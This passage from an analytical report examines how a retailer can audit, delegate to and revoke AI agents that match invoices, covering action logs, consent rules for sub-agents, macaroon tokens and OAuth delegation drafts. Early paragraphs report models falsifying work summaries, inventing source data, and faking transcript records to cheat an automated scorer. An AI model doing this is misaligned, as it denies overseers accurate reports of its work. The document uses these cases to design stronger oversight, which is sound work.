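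The objection about other clients is easier to meet. The operator can run a separate agent for each client, so that the retailer's records contain only the retailer's data. To protect trade secrets, the operator could keep the reasoning and put only a fingerprint of it in the audit trail. After an incident, an independent auditor bound to secrecy would read the reasoning and use the fingerprint to check that the operator had not changed it. The retailer would receive the auditor's findings, but not the reasoning itself.

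Even with full access, the retailer should treat the reasoning as weaker evidence than a log of what the agent did. A model generates its reasoning as text, and the software doesn't force its next action to follow from that text. A gateway, by contrast, records calls that passed through it.

The six cases that OpenAI published in September 2026, the earliest from October 2025, include several instances of models giving false accounts of their own work. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, altered summaries of its work to cover up mistakes. In another case, a model could not find the earnings figures it had been asked for, so it invented some and presented them as data from the requested source. These false accounts appeared in summaries and answers rather than reasoning records, and OpenAI warns that the cases do not show how often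 such behaviour occurs. But they are good reason to check an agent's explanation of a false match before accepting it.

The Hugging Face records complicate this ranking. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of actions, because some agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while another ran. All the false records the reviewers found were small tests. A search for agents that had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer found none, and many agents wrote openly about cheating. They believed an automated scorer would check their actions, and apparently did not expect it to read their reasoning. An agent that expected somebody to check its reasoning might falsify that instead.

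A log of actions is therefore better evidence than the agent's reasoning only if the agent can't alter the software that writes the log. In the invoice job, the gateway and the accounts system both run outside the operator's computers, so the agent would have to break into two other systems to falsify both logs. The reasoning still helps an auditor decide where to look. If the agent wrote that invoice INV-2051 contained an instruction to skip the delivery check, an auditor can open the invoice and see whether it does.

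### Testing an audit right

The retailer can test whether its audit right works before relying on it. It draws 100 completed operations at random from the accounts system's log. An outsider then receives the audit trail and the grants, but may not question the operator's staff. For each operation, the outsider must identify the grant, the person, the agent and its version, the decision and any approval. An operation counts as rebuilt only if the outsider finds all of these and they agree with the retailer's own records, such as the finance manager's list of approvals.

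Wijk and colleagues used a similar method to check how complete their transcripts were. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for only three of those 15, which rose to six after OpenAI ran a more detailed search. OpenAI then provided a much larger set, selected with a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the reviewers found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind six more.

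The test worked because they drew the sample from one record and looked for it in another. If they had drawn actions from the 285 transcripts, they would have found a transcript for every action and learned nothing about the missing transcripts. For the same reason, the retailer has to draw its sample from the accounts system, not the audit trail.

A score of 93 out of 100 means the true share is probably between 86% and 97%. In a month with 2,500 operations, 93% would leave 175 that nobody could explain. Even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, or 75 operations a month. A random sample is also likely to miss rare events. If the agent made five improper changes in a month, a sample of 100 would have only about an 18% chance of including any of them. The outsider should therefore also try to rebuild every refused request and every match above €10,000.

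The retailer could run the test before the agent starts work, then every three months, and again whenever the operator changes the model or the logging. The contract could set a pass mark of, say, 98 out of 100 and let the retailer suspend the agent until the operator meets it. An agent that used the clerk's login would score zero, even with a complete and unaltered log, because no entry would name the agent.

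## Who must consent when an agent passes its authority on?

Suppose invoice agent 7 divides the month's 500 invoices among ten sub-agents, and each of those starts five more to handle ten invoices apiece. The retailer's audit trail now contains 60 unfamiliar names. The contract requires the operator to ask before passing the access on, but it was written with other companies in mind, so it is unclear whether the operator had to ask 60 times, once or not at all.

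### The rule for people

Under section 3.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a legal agent may appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. A subagent is a person appointed to perform tasks that the legal agent has accepted for the principal. The legal agent remains responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

The authority to delegate can be implied. A retailer that hires a company must expect the company's staff to do the work. It probably does not expect the company to give a second firm access to the retailer's accounts, so the company would need clearer permission for that.

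Passing on work is separate from passing on access. Ibrahim and Li start from contract law, where delegation means transferring a duty. The delegator assigns the duty, the delegate performs it, and the obligee is entitled to the performance. If the operator pays another firm to interpret an unusual credit note, the retailer is the obligee. The operator can send the firm a copy with the names removed, without giving it access to the accounts system.

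European data protection law has two kinds of consent, specific consent to a named helper and general consent with a right to object. If the finance manager does nothing, the helper can start only under general consent.

A sub-agent may finish its work before anyone can object, so a retailer that gives general consent to sub-agents has to describe in advance which ones it would accept.

### A new program or a new party

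The Restatement's rule concerns persons, so a sub-agent on the operator's own computers is hardly a new party whose appointment would need authority. A text-recognition company that receives a scanned invoice is a new party, and the operator needs the retailer's authority to involve it, even if the exchange takes two seconds.

Some cases fall in between. The operator may run the sub-agent itself but use a language model on another company's servers, so the text of every invoice goes to that company. The retailer should therefore ask who receives its data as well as who runs the agent.

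Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a similar boundary for authorization servers in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*. Their draft is an individual submission to the IETF by employees of Alibaba, Cisco and Okta. It recommends asking the user whenever authority passes into another trust domain, unless an existing agreement covers that kind of transfer. Even within one domain, it recommends asking about high-risk operations and agents the user has not authorised before. Asking within a domain is sensible, because an untested sub-agent may still make mistakes even when common ownership settles who is liable for them.

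### Sixty sub-agents

If ten sub-agents each start five more, there are 60 in total (10 + 10 × 5). If the finance manager spends two minutes on each, she needs two hours a month. People also tend to check the last requests in a long series less carefully than the first. She could instead consent to a class of sub-agents or to a maximum depth, which limits how many times authority may pass from one agent to the next.

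| Consent to | Requests | What the finance manager decides | What she leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sub-agent | 60 | Whether this one may do this work | Little, if she reads every request |
| A class | 1 | Who may run the sub-agents, and for which operations | Which members of the class the operator uses |
| A maximum depth of two | 1 | How far the authority may travel | How many sub-agents there are and who runs them |

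A depth limit restricts how many times authority can be handed on in a chain, but not how many sub-agents can receive it. Liu and colleagues recommend a default maximum of five hand-overs. If every sub-agent in the example kept starting five more until that limit, there would be 10 + 50 + 250 + 1,250 + 6,250 = 7,810 of them. A retailer that wants to limit the number of sub-agents has to set that limit separately. The draft recommends a depth limit partly for technical reasons. Each hand-over adds 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token, so five can add as much as 5 kilobytes, and many web servers accept only 8 kilobytes of such data by default.

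Consent to a class of sub-agents works better if the class is described precisely. In the draft's example, a user lets an agent delegate inventory operations to any agent in one named domain. The server may then skip asking for consent, but it should record that it did so. For the operations in Schedule A, the retailer could accept any sub-agent that the operator runs itself with a model the retailer has tested. If the operator changes to an untested model, its sub-agents no longer belong to the class and the operator has to ask again.

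### Passing on less than one has

A class determines who may receive authority, but the retailer also needs to limit how much each sub-agent gets. Attenuation means that every hand-over can reduce the authority and none can increase it. After *n* hand-overs, the remaining authority is

*A*ₙ = *A*₀ ∩ *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ

Here *A*₀ is the first grant, each *C* is a limit that someone added when passing authority on, and ∩ keeps only what both sides allow. The first grant covers five operations on 500 invoices, or 2,500 combinations. Invoice agent 7 limits a sub-agent to 50 invoices, which leaves 250 combinations. That sub-agent limits the next one to reading ten of these invoices and their related records, which leaves four operations on ten invoices, or 40 combinations. A sub-agent that tried to add payments would change nothing, because *A*₀ never included them.

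The Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes attenuation a general requirement. An agent that passes on a task must restrict the new permission to the resources the task needs. Under this rule, an attacker who takes over the last sub-agent in the example gets 40 combinations instead of 2,500. The paper adds that MCP has no built-in way to restrict permissions like this, because a caller that can reach a tool can use all of it.

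### A macaroon in three steps

Tomašev and colleagues suggest building such permissions on macaroons, a type of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. A macaroon uses a keyed function H(*k*, *m*), which turns a key *k* and a text *m* into a short string called a seal. Nobody can calculate the seal without the key, or work out the key from the seal.

1. The accounts system has a secret key *K*. It writes down the grant, calculates *s*₀ = H(*K*, grant), and gives both the grant and *s*₀ to invoice agent 7.
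2. The agent adds the limit "only invoices INV-2001 to INV-2050" and calculates *s*₁ = H(*s*₀, first limit). It gives the sub-agent the grant, the limit and *s*₁, but keeps *s*₀ to itself.
3. The sub-agent adds "only reading, and only INV-2001 to INV-2010" and calculates *s*₂ = H(*s*₁, second limit). It passes on the grant, both limits and *s*₂.

When the last sub-agent makes a call, the accounts system recalculates all three seals, starting from *K*. If the final seal equals *s*₂ and the call is within both limits, the system carries out the call.

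The last sub-agent could add a third limit, because the calculation needs only *s*₂, which it has. To remove the second limit, it would need *s*₁, the seal for the grant with only the first limit. It doesn't have *s*₁ and can't calculate it from *s*₂. If it deletes the second limit from the text, the accounts system calculates *s*₁, which doesn't match the *s*₂ it was sent, and refuses the call.

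This fails if an agent passes on its own seal along with the new one. The accounts system must also be able to interpret every limit, and must refuse a call if it can't. Macaroons are safer than ordinary tokens in this respect, because a service that can't interpret an ordinary token's "act" field may ignore it.

Macaroons are also fast, because an agent can add a limit without contacting any server. The operator could equip 60 sub-agents without a token exchange. However, the retailer's authorization server would have no record of the sub-agents, so it could not prompt anyone for consent.

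### What attenuation leaves open

The formula limits how much authority an agent can pass on but does not restrict who receives it. A sub-agent could give its 40 combinations to a competitor of the supplier, and every seal would still be correct.

Limiting each agent separately doesn't limit the total. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they can buy two. Similarly, if the retailer let the invoice job open 50 supplier records and agent 7 copied this limit into ten tokens, the sub-agents could open 500 records. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared count from which each agent reserves its part before acting. Checking what is left and reserving it must be a single step, or two agents could both take the last item.

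Even if the retailer marks the token "only for reader 3", or ties it to a key that reader 3 cannot export, reader 3 can still use its authority for someone else. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains that if two parties can exchange messages, the one with access can act for the one without. For example, an outside company can ask reader 3 for invoice INV-2004, and reader 3 can fetch it with its own token and send a copy. The token never leaves reader 3, and the accounts system receives only an authorised reader's request for an invoice.

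A ban on sub-delegation therefore needs a promise from the operator that its agents will not act for anyone else, and a right to audit whether the operator keeps it. The accounts system's log contains only reader 3's name, so the auditor needs the operator's record of outgoing connections, which would show the text-recognition company's address. The retailer could also insist that the agents run in a closed environment that can reach only the accounts system and the language model. This would remove the channel that the argument depends on, but would also stop the agents from using any outside service the retailer might have approved.

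The argument also counts against an overly strict ban. If the text-recognition company has its own narrow token, the retailer can see the company's calls and cut it off. If the contract forbids such a token, an operator with a backlog may be tempted to have reader 3 fetch the invoices instead, and the retailer would lose both the record of the company's access and the ability to end it.

### Who else was in the chain?

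When an agent passes on authority openly, through a token exchange, the server can record each hand-over. RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, places one "act" field inside another:

```
{
  "sub":  "retailer/finance-manager",
  "act":  { "sub": "operator/reader-3",
            "act": { "sub": "operator/invoice-agent-7" } }
}
```

The outer "act" field names the current actor, reader 3, and the inner one names the agent that gave reader 3 its authority. Under the standard, a service may base its decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed just for information. If an unapproved company were in the chain between agent 7 and reader 3, the accounts system could log its name but would not be allowed to refuse the call for that reason. The authorization server would have to refuse the exchange earlier.

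The authorization server writes the inner names by itself, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the names don't prove that agent 7 agreed to the hand-over. They also don't show which limits applied at each stage.

Three drafts from 2026 are meant to fill these gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) mainly standardises how tokens name actors. Services would evaluate the subject and the current actor together, for example the finance manager and reader 3. By design, the draft leaves each company to decide who may act for whom. This version expired on 1 November 2026.

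The draft by Liu and colleagues adds a signed record for each hand-over. For the one from agent 7 to reader 3, it might contain:

```
delegator:   operator/invoice-agent-7
delegatee:   operator/reader-3
time:        2026-11-02 09:04 UTC
scope:       invoice.read order.read delivery.read supplier.read
summary:     read ten invoices and their related records
signatures:  authorization server; invoice agent 7
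```

The server checks that the new scope is no broader than the old one, and it can mark some operations as impossible to pass on. The agent's signature is optional but recommended. With both signatures, the server cannot invent a hand-over, and the operator can hardly deny that its agent made one. Because the server also signs the whole token, reader 3 cannot delete a record to hide who was involved.

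The draft also lets the server pause for consent. The server answers agent 7's request with an "interaction_required" error and a link. The finance manager follows the link and sees who would receive which authority, and whether that authority would leave the operator's domain. If she agrees, agent 7 repeats its request and gets the token. This process can support any of the consent rules in the table above, but whoever runs the server chooses the rule.

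*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a conflict between consent and secrecy, since an operator may want to hide its suppliers from its client. The draft lets a token show the full chain of actors, a selection of it, or only the current actor. For each option, the companies can either trust the server's account of the chain or require every actor to sign its own step, which makes six variants.

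Only some of these options are good enough for the retailer. If its consent depends on who took part, the accounts system has to receive their names. Prasad and colleagues caution that showing only the current actor is insufficient for such decisions. The operator and the retailer could compromise by having the authorization server check the full chain and refuse any company not on the approved list, while the accounts system receives only the current actor's name.

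An agent joins this chain only when it acts towards the next agent, so receiving a token does not by itself create an entry. For that case, the draft has an optional receipt, which the recipient signs to confirm that it has accepted responsibility for the hand-over. An operator could require this receipt from the text-recognition company before sending the first scan.

None of the three drafts is a standard. Liu's and Prasad's current versions expire on 8 and 17 December 2026, and the proposals may still change or be abandoned. The drafts also can't reveal an agent with read access that quietly fetches invoices for someone else, because that involves no token exchange.

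### Withdrawing authority that came by two routes

Consent should be reversible, but that gets complicated if a sub-agent works for more than one agent. Suppose the operator also runs agent 9, which handles credit notes, and both agents use reader 3. Reader 3 in turn uses an outside agent that belongs to the text-recognition company:

```
finance manager → agent 7 → reader 3 → outside agent
finance manager → agent 9 → reader 3
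```

The retailer now withdraws the hand-over from agent 7 to reader 3. A system that removes everything below that point would shut down reader 3 and the outside agent, and would also stop agent 9's credit notes. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls this over-revocation. If agent 9 didn't exist, reader 3 and the outside agent should both lose their authority, but a system that covers only the operator's own agents would miss the outside one. This opposite error is under-revocation.

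VERA removes exactly those agents that have no remaining route to the original grant. If *G* is the network of hand-overs and *e* the one withdrawn, the agents that lose their authority are

*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

where reach(*G*) is the set of agents that the finance manager's authority reaches, and \ means "except". With agent 9 in place, everyone stays reachable and *T* is empty. Without agent 9, *T* contains reader 3 and the outside agent.

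When the retailer withdraws several hand-overs at once, a program has to take all of them out of the network before it checks who is still reachable. For example, if the retailer withdraws both hand-overs to reader 3 and the program examines them one at a time, it finds each time that the other route still exists, and removes nobody.

To test the method, the researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a common tool for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent held authority from more than one source. VERA correctly preserved all 320 shared agents that a system of the first kind would have shut down. The results show that sharing arises in ordinary designs, but not how often companies share agents, because the researchers picked the workflows.

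In VERA, one route is enough. It does not cover the case where the retailer's rules require both the finance manager and the purchasing manager to approve, so that losing either approval should end the authority. How much the retailer should withdraw also depends on the reason. If it no longer needs agent 7's readers, it should withdraw just the one hand-over. If somebody has stolen reader 3's key, it should block reader 3 altogether, however many routes reader 3 has.

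A correct calculation still has to reach the systems that accept the tokens, and VERA does not handle that delivery. The delegation-chain draft recommends tokens that last 5 to 15 minutes, so that an agent soon loses access even if the system accepting its tokens receives no notice of the withdrawal. Even after withdrawal, as Zhou and Zhang observe, a service may still complete a request it has received, and nobody can recall information that a recipient already has. The outside text-recognition company could copy every scan in the first ten minutes, so in its case careful consent beforehand matters more than fast withdrawal.

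### Rules for the whole chain

*Intelligent AI Delegation* combines attenuation with rules about who may delegate, who checks the work and who is liable. It proposes a "meta-permission", which governs what an agent may grant to others. An agent that matches invoices well may be unable to judge whether a text-recognition service is trustworthy, so Tomašev and colleagues would have it consult an outside verifier to examine the proposed hand-over and approve the permissions. The retailer could let agent 7 grant read access but not write access, and name its finance manager as the verifier for any hand-over to another company.

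Monitoring would follow the chain of contracts. The retailer cannot monitor the text-recognition company directly, so the operator does, and sends the retailer a signed report on the company's work along with the results. The retailer must then judge how well the operator monitors others, perhaps with the help of an independent certifier. A careless operator could sign every report without reading it, so a signed report is weaker evidence than the retailer's own log, though it does identify who is responsible.

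If the text-recognition company caused a loss, the retailer would claim it from the operator, and the operator would claim it from the company. The operator could not avoid liability by blaming a subcontractor. This matches the Restatement's rule for subagents.

As a delegation chain gets longer, each party's recourse becomes less direct. The framework therefore includes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and obtain new authority from a person. An AI agent has no money, so in practice the operator would have to take on the liability. If the contract caps that liability at €24,000, the retailer might prefer that the agent stop and obtain new authority.

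Tomašev and colleagues report no experiment, and much of their framework is designed for future markets in which agents bid for each other's work. But its rules on permissions and liability don't depend on such a market, and an operator and a retailer could adopt them now.

Such rules need a grant that records the relevant facts. At a webinar on 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank listed what every grant should contain, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. She was speaking about agents that deal with government services, but the list fits the invoice job:

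| The grant should record | Possible entry for the invoice job |
|---|---|
| The principal | The retailer |
| Who grants the authority | The finance manager |
| The actor | Invoice agent 7, run by the operator |
| The permitted acts and their limits | The five operations in Schedule A; approval for matches above €10,000 |
| Whether the actor may act alone or only jointly | Alone |
| Validity and status | Until 31 December 2026; active |
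| Whether the actor may delegate further | Yes, to sub-agents that the operator runs itself; any other company only by name |

Ordinary OAuth tokens usually lack the last entry, so a service cannot tell from the token whether the grantor would have accepted a sub-agent. The entry on joint action determines which withdrawal rule applies, because VERA's calculation is correct only when an actor may rely on a single route. Biometric Update reports that Eichholtzer said the means of confirming that an action falls within an agent's authority are still "to be built".

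For the invoice job, the retailer could put the rule on further delegation into the contract as follows:

> (1) For the operations in Schedule A, the operator may use sub-agents that it runs itself on models the retailer has tested. No more than 60 may work at once, and authority may pass from one agent to another at most twice. (2) No other company may receive the retailer's data or access until the finance manager has approved that company by name. (3) Every sub-agent must use a token that names it and allows only its part of the work. (4) No agent may use its access on behalf of anyone who is not permitted that access under this clause. The retailer may inspect the operator's record of outgoing connections to check this. (5) The operator is liable for the acts of every sub-agent and company it brings in, as for its own.

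Under this clause, the finance manager receives one request about the text-recognition company and none about the 60 sub-agents. The clause relies on the operator to classify its sub-agents honestly, so the fourth point includes an inspection right.

### A trial between companies

These arguments favour consent to a class of sub-agents, with separate consent for each outside company, but they rest on invented numbers and legal analogy. A trial could compare rules that require consent to each sub-agent, to a class, or to a maximum depth of delegation. Researchers would recruit pairs of companies that already work together, one as grantor and the other as operator, and randomly assign one rule to each pair. They would not test all three rules on the same finance manager because her habits under one might affect the next.

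With the companies' agreement, the researchers would occasionally have an operator's agent propose an unsuitable helper, such as one on an untested model or from an unknown company, and count how often the helper got access to a copy of the accounts. If 40% of unsuitable helpers got access under one rule and 20% under another, about 80 attempts per rule would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Seven pairs per rule, with four attempts a month each, could supply these in three months. But one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the trial would probably need more pairs.

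The researchers would also measure the finance managers' time, the delay to each invoice, and how long a withdrawn helper kept working. Consent to each sub-agent might be worth two hours a month if it kept out far more unsuitable helpers than consent to a class, but not if both kept out about the same number. A depth limit should do badly at keeping out helpers run by outside companies, because it doesn't restrict who runs a helper.

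The trial should also look for undeclared helpers. The researchers could compare each operator's outgoing connections with the helpers it had reported. They could also mix in invoices from invented suppliers, each with an email address that appears nowhere else. A message to one of these addresses would show that the invoice had reached someone not in the records. If undeclared helpers were most common where operators had to ask 60 times, the strictest rule would give the retailer the least control over who handles its invoices.
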